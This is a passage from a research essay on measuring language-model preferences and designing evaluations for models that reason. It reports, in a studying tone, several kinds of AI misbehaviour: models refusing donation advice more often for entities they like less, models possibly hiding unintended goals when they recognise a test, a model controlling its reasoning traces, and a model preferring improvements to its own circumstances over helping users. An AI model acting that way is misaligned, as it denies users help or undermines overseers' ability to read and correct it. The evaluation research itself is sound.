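In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models, which they did not name. They asked each model to choose the entity it preferred from every pair in a list of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, so each model's preferences were much the same whether it compared two entities or ordered a long list.

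The researchers then looked for the same preferences in other tasks.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
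| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Higher accuracy for preferred entities in two models, no clear benefit in the other three |
| Web research and hacking challenges on behalf of an entity | No significant effect in any model |

A correlation of 0.98 between the answers to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" isn't very surprising, because the questions are almost the same. Dividing a sum of money is a slightly harder test. The refusals matter more to users, who may get less help with some donations without knowing why.

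The effects on accuracy were tiny. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, preference and accuracy had a correlation of 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. One of the other three models tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred. The researchers acknowledge that the research and hacking tests were too small to detect a weak effect.

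These results fit well with those of Zhou and Ackerman. Donation advice and forced choices both require the model to compare two entities. Answering a reading question or writing an essay about bike lanes involves no comparison between outcomes. A model with rankings but little motivation would give consistent advice and put the same effort into every essay. A difference of half a percentage point in reading accuracy wouldn't conflict with the writing results either, because an effect that small could easily go unnoticed in the writing tasks.

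But the advice does show that a ranking can matter even if it doesn't motivate the model. If a model ranks lives differently by nationality, that ranking can affect whom it recommends for aid. Ackerman suggests in the blog post that seemingly misaligned preferences are probably not a safety concern if they don't motivate a model, but that is too reassuring if people ask the model to choose.

Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so their results concern quick answers. In most of the tests, they also wrote the start of the model's reply or told the model how to start it, to prevent refusals. They think the preferences probably reflect associations learned in training. Their correlations don't show that the preferences caused the advice. If the training data contained frequent praise for a charity, for example, the model might both prefer it and recommend it.

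### Preferences between tasks

Models may have preferences about which task they do, even if they have none about the reward. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. Among tasks with outputs of the same length, they picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. These choices directly affected behaviour because the models then had to do the version they chose.

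In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that such preferences also correlate with better performance. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate conversations, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did the tasks, as judged by a language model, with coefficients of 0.33 to 0.41. The researchers describe this as comparable to the relationship between motivation and performance in people.

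This doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman, who kept the task the same and changed only the reward. Comparing different tasks makes it hard to separate motivation from ability. One of the low-rated tasks was counting from one to a billion, which a model would do badly however hard it tried. Ackerman suggests in a reply under his post that a model's rating of a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do.

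Nahum and colleagues also ran a test closer to the writing competition, in which they added a sentence promising $1,000 for completing the task. The models then reported more motivation and chose the task more often, but the motivating sentences did not consistently improve their work. Telling them the task was futile or meaningless reduced their effort and performance. The models were conversational models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, with no separate thinking mode, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason at length.

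### The same choice in another setting

A utility may also fail to predict choices that still require a comparison. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions about principles and then had them make choices in specific cases. For each question, it compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often its choices followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

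Some of these differences are not really inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would also swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. The researchers count its refusal to hit two people as a departure from its principle, though someone can accept one death to save five lives and reject two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. For the specific version, the researchers told the model that it was Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. The general question is about what most people do, so the answer doesn't commit the model to a preference of its own.

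In the dating question, GPT-4.1 still didn't mention that gender influenced its choice. As Peter, it chose the more attractive partner, but as Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the richer one. When the researchers asked why, it talked about compatibility. The choices were single words or letters without written reasoning, so this explanation came after the answer. A reasoning trace written before the answer might have been more accurate, but this experiment didn't test that.

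Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied how models share money. In their version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share p of a pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A offers nothing. The researchers fitted the utility function

V = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

where α measures how much Player A dislikes keeping more than half, and β how much it dislikes keeping less than half. Below an even split, offering one more percentage point of the pot costs Player A one point and reduces the inequality by two. Player A should therefore offer half if α is above 0.5, and nothing if it is below 0.5. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the fitted α was about 2.6, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers put the average for people at about 0.42.

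Scout's offers depended heavily on its role. It offered about 45% of the pot when playing Player A, but recommended offering only about 1% when advising Player A. When the researchers described a choice with the same payoffs as a currency trade, it offered nothing, which would require an α below 0.5. In the published currency example, the model says what a trader should do, so part of the change may again come from being an adviser. The buyer in that version is also an institution that gets a discount, so the choice may not seem to involve fairness.

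Estimates of patience were even less stable. In another task, models decided whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. The researchers estimated a discount factor, which is the value of a payment in the next period as a fraction of the same payment now. Google's Gemma 3 looked more patient when the offers were for a job than when they were for a financial asset, with an estimate of about 0.82 compared with 0.58. Microsoft's Phi 4 looked much less patient when the offers were for a job, with an estimate of 0.20 compared with about 0.58 for the asset.

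Cook and colleagues varied whether the models had to write a rationale with their offers in the dictator game, and this usually made little difference. They also found that, in the waiting task, versions of Phi 4 trained to reason were less consistent than the ordinary version and accepted more offers that paid less than waiting. The models often recognised the games from economics textbooks, so a written rationale may repeat what the model knows about the game rather than show how it values the money.

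### Deployment context

The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models the same forced-choice questions in five contexts. In one context, the model got only the question. In the others, it had to make the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

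In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and democracy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They differed significantly in 37% of these tests, whereas chance would produce about 5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only reworded the question and 5% when they changed the temperature. Context changed the choices in 31% of tests even on the two factual traits, democracy and life expectancy, so not every change reflects a change in values.

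The researchers also fitted Thurstone utilities to choices between 50 outcomes similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But that order includes easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease against nuclear war, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

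The sizes of the utilities changed more than their order. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero in every context and calculated the ratio between the utilities of each pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. An outcome worth twice as much as another in one context could therefore be worth about five times as much in a different one. Part of this variation is sampling noise, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true ratio stayed the same. Even so, the ratio measured in one context is a poor predictor of the ratio in another.

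The models also settled on an answer earlier in their reasoning when writing news articles (around the middle) than when given no added context (in the final third). This would fit preferences that the models construct from considerations raised by the context. However, choices followed the same general pattern across contexts when the models answered with a single token. Context can therefore change a choice without any written reasoning, and the differences in reasoning may only accompany a change that would have happened anyway.

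### Why a utility may fail to transfer

Some of these failures may occur because a fitted utility describes only how a model answers a certain type of question, as when its answers depend on letters or wording. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences that Slama and colleagues measured held up when the models ranked a long list or divided a sum of money.

Another explanation is that models have rankings but no motivation to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. This best explains why donation advice followed preferences closely while writing and reading performance hardly did. The cause could also be less permanent. Developers train models to do every task well for the user, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress the effect of preferences. In that case, a preference might still affect effort when the instructions are vague or the model has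 had less of this training.

A lack of motivation can't explain the results of Trhlik and colleagues, because their models still only had to say which outcome was better. It is more likely that each context brings up different considerations. A model writing a Reddit post may weigh the options differently, or it may choose what it thinks a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these possibilities, but in either case the fitted utility would predict choices in other contexts poorly.

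The writing results might also arise because the model considers different things when it writes. For example, a model writing an argument about bike lanes may never consider the pandas. A researcher could check this by describing the competition and asking the model which of two projects it would prefer the sponsor to fund. If it picked the same project as in the original forced choice, and still wrote equally well for both, a lack of motivation would be the better explanation.

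### The comparison with people

Human preferences also transfer imperfectly between tasks. Economists know that what people say they want differs from what they buy, and people give less in dictator games when the other player is more distant or anonymous. A person might not write a better essay to save 1,000 strangers than to save one. If imperfect transfer showed that a model has no preferences, it would show the same about people.

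This is a good objection to the claim that models have no real preferences, but their utilities still don't predict how well they write, whether or not human utilities have the same fault. The degree of transfer also matters, because rewards often make people work harder, whereas preferred outcomes had almost no effect on the models' writing.

Zhou and Ackerman did not run this test on human writers, so we don't yet know whether people would do better. A fair comparison would fit utilities to each person's choices, offer outcomes from the top and bottom of that person's ranking, and have the same judges compare the essays. Equal effort is weaker evidence of indifference in a language model than in a person. People get tired and bored, so they have a reason to save effort for what they care about, whereas a model has no obvious reason to hold back on any essay.

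## Designing evaluations for models that reason

An evaluator who offers a model pairs of options may want to predict how it will act in a product, find out whether it has goals its developers didn't intend, or learn what it would want for itself. The same answers can be good evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another. For example, if a model chooses between investment portfolios by answering with only a letter, its choices are little help in predicting what it would recommend as an adviser that first reasons for a page, but they could expose a bias that doesn't appear in that reasoning.

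| Claim | Reasoning setting | Response format | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a deployed model will act | The settings the product uses | The format the product uses | Correct predictions in tasks like the product's |
| Whether it has unintended goals | On and off, with readable traces if possible | Forced choices to find candidates, then open-ended tasks | The model pursues the goal in several contexts, at some cost, when no question asks about it |
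| What it would want for itself | On and off, reported separately | Choices the model can decline or call equal | Choices with real consequences that hold up across frames and match what the model reports |

Claims about a model's goals and wants need more evidence than predictions about a product, because a ranking that the model produces only when asked may not influence anything else it does.

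### The reasoning setting

Matching the product's reasoning setting prevents an evaluator from measuring a configuration that nobody uses, but one model can run at several settings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on which effort level to use, so two products built on that model may reason for very different lengths of time. Suppose a model takes a gamble in 30% of its answers at low effort and 70% at high effort, and three quarters of its use is at low effort. It takes the gamble 40% of the time overall, so a test at high effort alone would overstate the rate by 30 percentage points.

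Someone looking for unintended goals should run the model with thinking on and off where possible, although many current models make that difficult. Testing only one setting would miss preferences that appear only in the other. A preference that appears only with thinking off may be an association that reasoning overrides, while one that appears only with thinking on may come from a norm that the model adopts in its reasoning trace.

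A comparison between thinking on and thinking off should change as little as possible apart from the reasoning. When Ajayi and colleagues turned thinking on, they also told the model to reason through the question, so either the reasoning trace or the instruction could have changed the answers. It would be cleaner to use the same neutral request for a final answer in both conditions, then check the thinking-off replies for visible reasoning.

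The position of the answer also matters. Wang and colleagues told models to put their choice on the first line and then do the task. A model without hidden thinking has to choose before it writes anything else, while a model with hidden thinking may reason at length first. An evaluator who sends this prompt to both would be comparing quick choices with deliberate ones.

### How much the trace decides

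If a model chooses option A half the time, its reasoning may lead to different choices on different occasions, or the reasoning may leave the choice open every time. An evaluator with access to the reasoning traces can measure which by sampling many traces for one question, cutting each just before it states a conclusion, and drawing the final answer many times from each.

Count A as 1 and B as 0, and let q be the probability of A after a particular trace. If q̄ is the average of q over all traces, the variance of the answer splits exactly into two parts:

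q̄(1 − q̄) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The average of q(1 − q) is the variance within traces, which remains after the model has finished reasoning. The variance of q is the variance between traces. The table shows two models that each choose A half the time.

| Effect of the traces | Within traces | Between traces | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every trace leaves the odds at 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
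| Half the traces give A a 95% chance, half give it 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the within-trace variance is 0.95 × 0.05, and the between-trace variance is 0.45², because every q differs from the average by 0.45. Between-trace variance makes up 81% of the total, so the trace largely determines the choice. In the top row, the choice doesn't depend on the trace and is made at random when the model writes its answer.

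A utility function would assign both models a gap of zero, but if new wording made traces favouring A more common, only the bottom-row model's choices would shift.

The calculation needs a correction because the evaluator only estimates q. With ten answers per trace, the model whose traces all leave the odds even will produce some traces with seven A's and others with three. The estimated q's have a variance of about 0.025, although the true variance is zero. With K answers per trace, she estimates the within-trace variance by multiplying the average of the estimated q(1 − q) by K/(K − 1). She then subtracts 1/K of that from the variance of the estimated q's.

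She also needs many traces, not just many answers. Suppose she collects 1,000 answers from the model with divided traces. If each answer has its own trace, the standard error of the estimated choice rate is about 1.6 percentage points. If she draws 100 answers from each of ten traces, the standard error is about 14 points, because all 100 answers from a trace depend on the same reasoning.

A large between-trace variance shows that something the model wrote affected its choice, since the question is the same in every run, but it doesn't show that a reason did. A model might happen to begin with "I lean towards A" and then argue for A, which would produce the same variance. Cutting the traces earlier can reveal this. If the answers after the first sentence already divide into 95% and 5%, the later arguments probably had little effect on the choice.

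Outsiders can't run this test on many closed models, because the traces are hidden and so can't be fed back to the model to sample from again. If the developer provides summaries of the reasoning, outsiders can run a weaker check. Suppose half the summaries emphasise safety, and the model picks A in 80% of those runs and 20% of the rest. The variance between the two groups is 0.3², or 0.09. If the summaries depend only on the traces, the variance between full traces must be at least that large, since grouping traces can only hide differences between them. The evaluator has to group the summaries by the considerations they contain and ignore any stated conclusion, or the result will be trivial.

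Developers can run the full test on their own models, and they sometimes give outsiders more access than usual. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days before the model's release, while assessing its ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). Someone studying preferences could use the same access to group full reasoning traces instead of summaries.

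### Refusal and indifference

Letting a model decline or call the options equal prevents an evaluator from mistaking a forced answer for a preference, but the rest of the prompt has to allow those answers. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a user to a model, including one matter on which the user is indifferent, such as whether a finish is vivid or muted. In three versions of the prompt, the model reports the preference in the description, makes a forced choice, or chooses from a menu that includes indifference. The study's standard prompt tells the model to pick exactly one option, which would contradict the menus, so the researchers removed that instruction from all three versions.

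This is also a useful calibration test, because the evaluator knows the correct answer. If a model correctly reports that the user is indifferent but picks vivid finishes in 90% of forced choices, the forced-choice format has produced an apparent preference that contradicts the user's description.

A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much the response format can affect task ratings. The models chose between pairs of twelve tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's published lists of the tasks Claude Opus 4 most and least preferred, from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In the free-form version, a model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and another model read the reply to find its choice. In the structured version, the software accepted only one of the two options as a reply.

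The researcher fitted utilities in the softmax form, with "Do nothing" set to zero. Every task's utility was on the same side of zero in both formats and for both models, but the sizes differed substantially. Some differences between the formats were too large for sampling error to explain.

In the free-form version, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. The refusals removed comparisons that would have shown how far apart these tasks were, so the estimates for them were much less certain. The structured version obtained the missing comparisons, but from choices the models would otherwise have declined to make. If a model won't help make any poison, the way it ranks poisons may predict nothing about what it does.

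The researcher speculated that the free-form version also gave the models more room to reason. Since the format changed both this and the opportunity to refuse, the experiment can't separate their effects. An experiment with four structured versions could separate them by independently varying whether the model has space to reason before choosing and whether it has a "neither" option.

Haiku's choices also suggest that its utilities don't simply add up. It rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of two of those same tasks. If each task is better than nothing and utilities add up, doing both should be better still. Haiku may have counted the extra work against the sequences, but the models never had to do the tasks they chose.

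Models may not choose "none of the above" even when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems that included this option. No model chose it when a valid answer existed. When none existed, three of the models chose it 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3% of the time. So adding the option didn't lead the models to avoid answerable questions, but a model that doesn't choose it may still lack a preference. These problems had correct answers, so the rates may not apply to questions about a model's own preferences.

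The same study compared free-form answers with multiple choice on questions where the information given didn't determine someone's preference. The two formats produced clearly different results in 39 of 79 comparisons. *GYROval* (2026), which tests cultural values, reviews earlier work and finds that researchers disagree about the direction of such effects. It cites a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". An evaluator therefore has to measure the format's effect on the questions at hand and can't rely on a standard adjustment.

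*Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas. It leaves these answers out of the rankings and reports their frequency separately. If a model answers A 30 times, B 10 times and "Equal" 60 times, leaving out the ties gives A 75% of the choices and a softmax gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41. Both summaries are legitimate, but a reader needs the number of ties to convert one into the other.

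Evaluations should also count "Equal" and "Depends" answers separately. "Equal" suggests that the model compared the options and preferred neither, while "Depends" suggests that its ranking would change with details missing from the question, which is useful evidence of a constructed preference.

### What to vary, and what to predict

Showing the options in both orders cancels a constant bias towards the first one, but not a bias towards a feature of one option, such as its wording. In *GYROval*, the second option is longer and more hedged on average. A model that prefers careful wording will favour that option in either position. The evaluator could write a short, plain version and a long, hedged version of each option, and use every combination.

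Evaluations need to vary the apparent purpose of a question as well as its phrasing. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview whether it would prefer an improvement to its own circumstances or a chance to help someone. Anthropic posed each choice in 30 combinations of wording and order, and the model's answer differed from its majority answer for that choice only 8% of the time. But when the alternative was minor help, such as saving a user a few hours, the model chose the improvement 59% of the time under a neutral prompt and 83% when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's model welfare team. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same mention raised the rate from 47% to 80%. Testing only paraphrases would have made these preferences look very stable.

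Changing the task context matters for similar reasons, as the experiments with news articles and Reddit posts showed. Whether the model treats the question as a test deserves special attention. In the small experiment on task ratings, Haiku sometimes wrote that the harmful options were there to test it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a broader measurement by Anthropic, based on models' internal activity. Anthropic found evidence linking awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

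The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness of being tested makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters for claims about unintended goals because a model might hide a goal only when it recognises a test. An evaluator can present the same choice in an obvious test and in ordinary work, and report any difference in what the model chooses. But the model may recognise both as tests, so finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

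Other questions should test whether a choice comes from a preference or a rule. Suppose an evaluator offers a sure 10 tokens or a 50% chance of 22, and adds that the program will delete all the tokens immediately after the draw. An agent that values having tokens has no reason to prefer either option, but one that calculates expected value from whatever numbers appear in the question will take the gamble. This test works only if the model can answer that it is indifferent. The evaluator should also ask the model what will happen to the tokens, in case it ignored the deletion or didn't believe it. To test for a rule against crossing a threshold, she can change the odds of crossing it and see whether the choice changes.

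The evaluator should then use the fitted utilities to predict behaviour in a new task, and write down the prediction before running the task. The prediction should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming the model always chooses the larger number or the less harmful option. Otherwise the utilities may add nothing to that rule. Ladder tests, which check that the model chooses better versions of an outcome more often, are a sensible first step, but a model can pass them and still fail to act on its ranking.

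A finding of no effect is informative only if the test could have detected one. Suppose a model's essays win more than 50% of comparisons when it is offered rewards it prefers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 780 comparisons, excluding ties. To detect a 51% win rate, she needs nearly 20,000. It also helps to include a prompt that is known to change performance, like the appeal for maximum effort in the essay experiment.

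### Preference tests in system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain some of the largest preference tests of current models. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used a language model to help write 3,600 tasks. Most resembled everyday requests, while 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful tasks and tasks that let the model explore what it liked. Each time, the model saw two tasks and had to complete the one it preferred. A 50-round Swiss tournament, which matches opponents with similar records, produced an Elo rating for each task.

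Elo ratings, which come from chess, are softmax utilities on a different scale. A lead of 400 points implies odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of softmax utility equals about 174 points. If every task appeared once per round, the tournament used 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of all possible pairs.

The ratings were fairly stable across framings. When Anthropic rephrased the question casually, described a shared queue of tasks, or asked which task was most enjoyable or engaging, the correlations between ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. When it asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences was only 0.48. That lower correlation is good evidence that the model wasn't simply choosing whatever it considered most useful to people.

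Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 combines a tournament of 3,640 tasks with a more controlled test. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differ in one respect, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. Like earlier models, Mythos 5.1 preferred less harmful tasks. It also preferred tasks that called for invention or let it shape the outcome, and it slightly preferred harder tasks, except for the hardest.

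Neither card's section on task preferences states whether the model reasoned before choosing. The Mythos Preview card includes an example of the model's reasoning, in which it chooses an art installation over a cheap water filter because the installation is more captivating. The example shows that the model can give reasons for a choice, but not whether it reasoned before every choice in the tournament or how long the reasoning traces were. The sections also don't explain how refusals were counted, which matters most for the lowest-rated tasks, because a Swiss tournament pairs unpopular tasks with each other, and GPT-5 mini and Haiku often refused such pairs in free-form replies.

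Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, also assessed two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It reported liking creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. In Anthropic's tournament, by contrast, Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more strongly than earlier models did. Differences in the model version, tasks or prompts could explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both tests on the same version, any claim that this model likes complex work depends on a single method of asking.

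Eleos also found a good way to separate a model's own preferences from its willingness to serve the user. Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to. When the prompt said the user didn't mind whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones, a difference that direct instructions would not have revealed.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newer card for those two models, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the welfare assessment contained few surprises. Anthropic writes in the September card that character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare could all affect the results of such assessments, and that it can't yet separate their effects.

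### Deliberate answers or quick ones

Some evaluators will want to count only the answers a model gives after reasoning. A model that has worked through the options is less likely to have misread them, and its choices are usually more consistent. If Hausman is right that a preference is a judgement that takes everything relevant into account, a single forward pass may not be enough to form one. People similarly give more weight to a patient's considered decision about surgery than to her first reaction.

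The case for quick answers is that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to replace a preference with something easier to defend. The women who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it afterward. A reasoning model may also rehearse a position it learned in training. In interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 warned in 93.9% of its responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own thinking, which makes a reasoning trace less reliable evidence of how the model chose. With an open-weight model, a quick answer also lets the evaluator read the exact token scores.

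There is no general reason to treat a model's quick answers as better evidence of its preferences than the answers it reaches by reasoning. Training shapes quick answers too, and they are often more sensitive to the order of the options. Limiting the model to a single token reduces its opportunity to rationalize a choice, but also to correct a mistake.

Where possible, evaluators should choose the reasoning setting based on the claim they are testing. For predictions about a product, they should use the product's own setting. In a search for unintended goals, quick answers can help find candidates, since a tendency that reasoning usually suppresses could still matter when the model reasons briefly. Evaluators then have to check whether the tendency affects what the model does at the settings people use.

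When the question is what a model would want for itself, there isn't enough reason to let either kind of answer override the other. A choice that stays the same in both settings is the best candidate for a preference worth respecting. If the choices differ, it is better to report the difference than to average them, because the average would describe neither setting.

### What to report

The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how five models treat other AI agents, for example whether they support one that expresses distress. The paper calls this "apparent" welfare regard, because behaviour that looks like concern for another model may have a different cause. Similarly, "chose creative tasks in 70% of pairs at high effort" is a safer conclusion than "wants to do creative work".

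A report on a model's preferences should state:

- the claim it is meant to support, and the product or setting to which the claim applies
- the model version, the effort level, and whether the replies actually contained reasoning
- the full prompt, including where the answer had to appear and whether the choice had consequences
- the number of refusals, ties and unreadable answers, and how the fit treated them
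- the results for each order, wording and context, before any averaging
- the number of separate traces per question and, if the evaluator could resample them, the variance within and between traces
- how well the utilities predicted behaviour in a new task, compared with a simple rule, and the smallest effect the test could have detected
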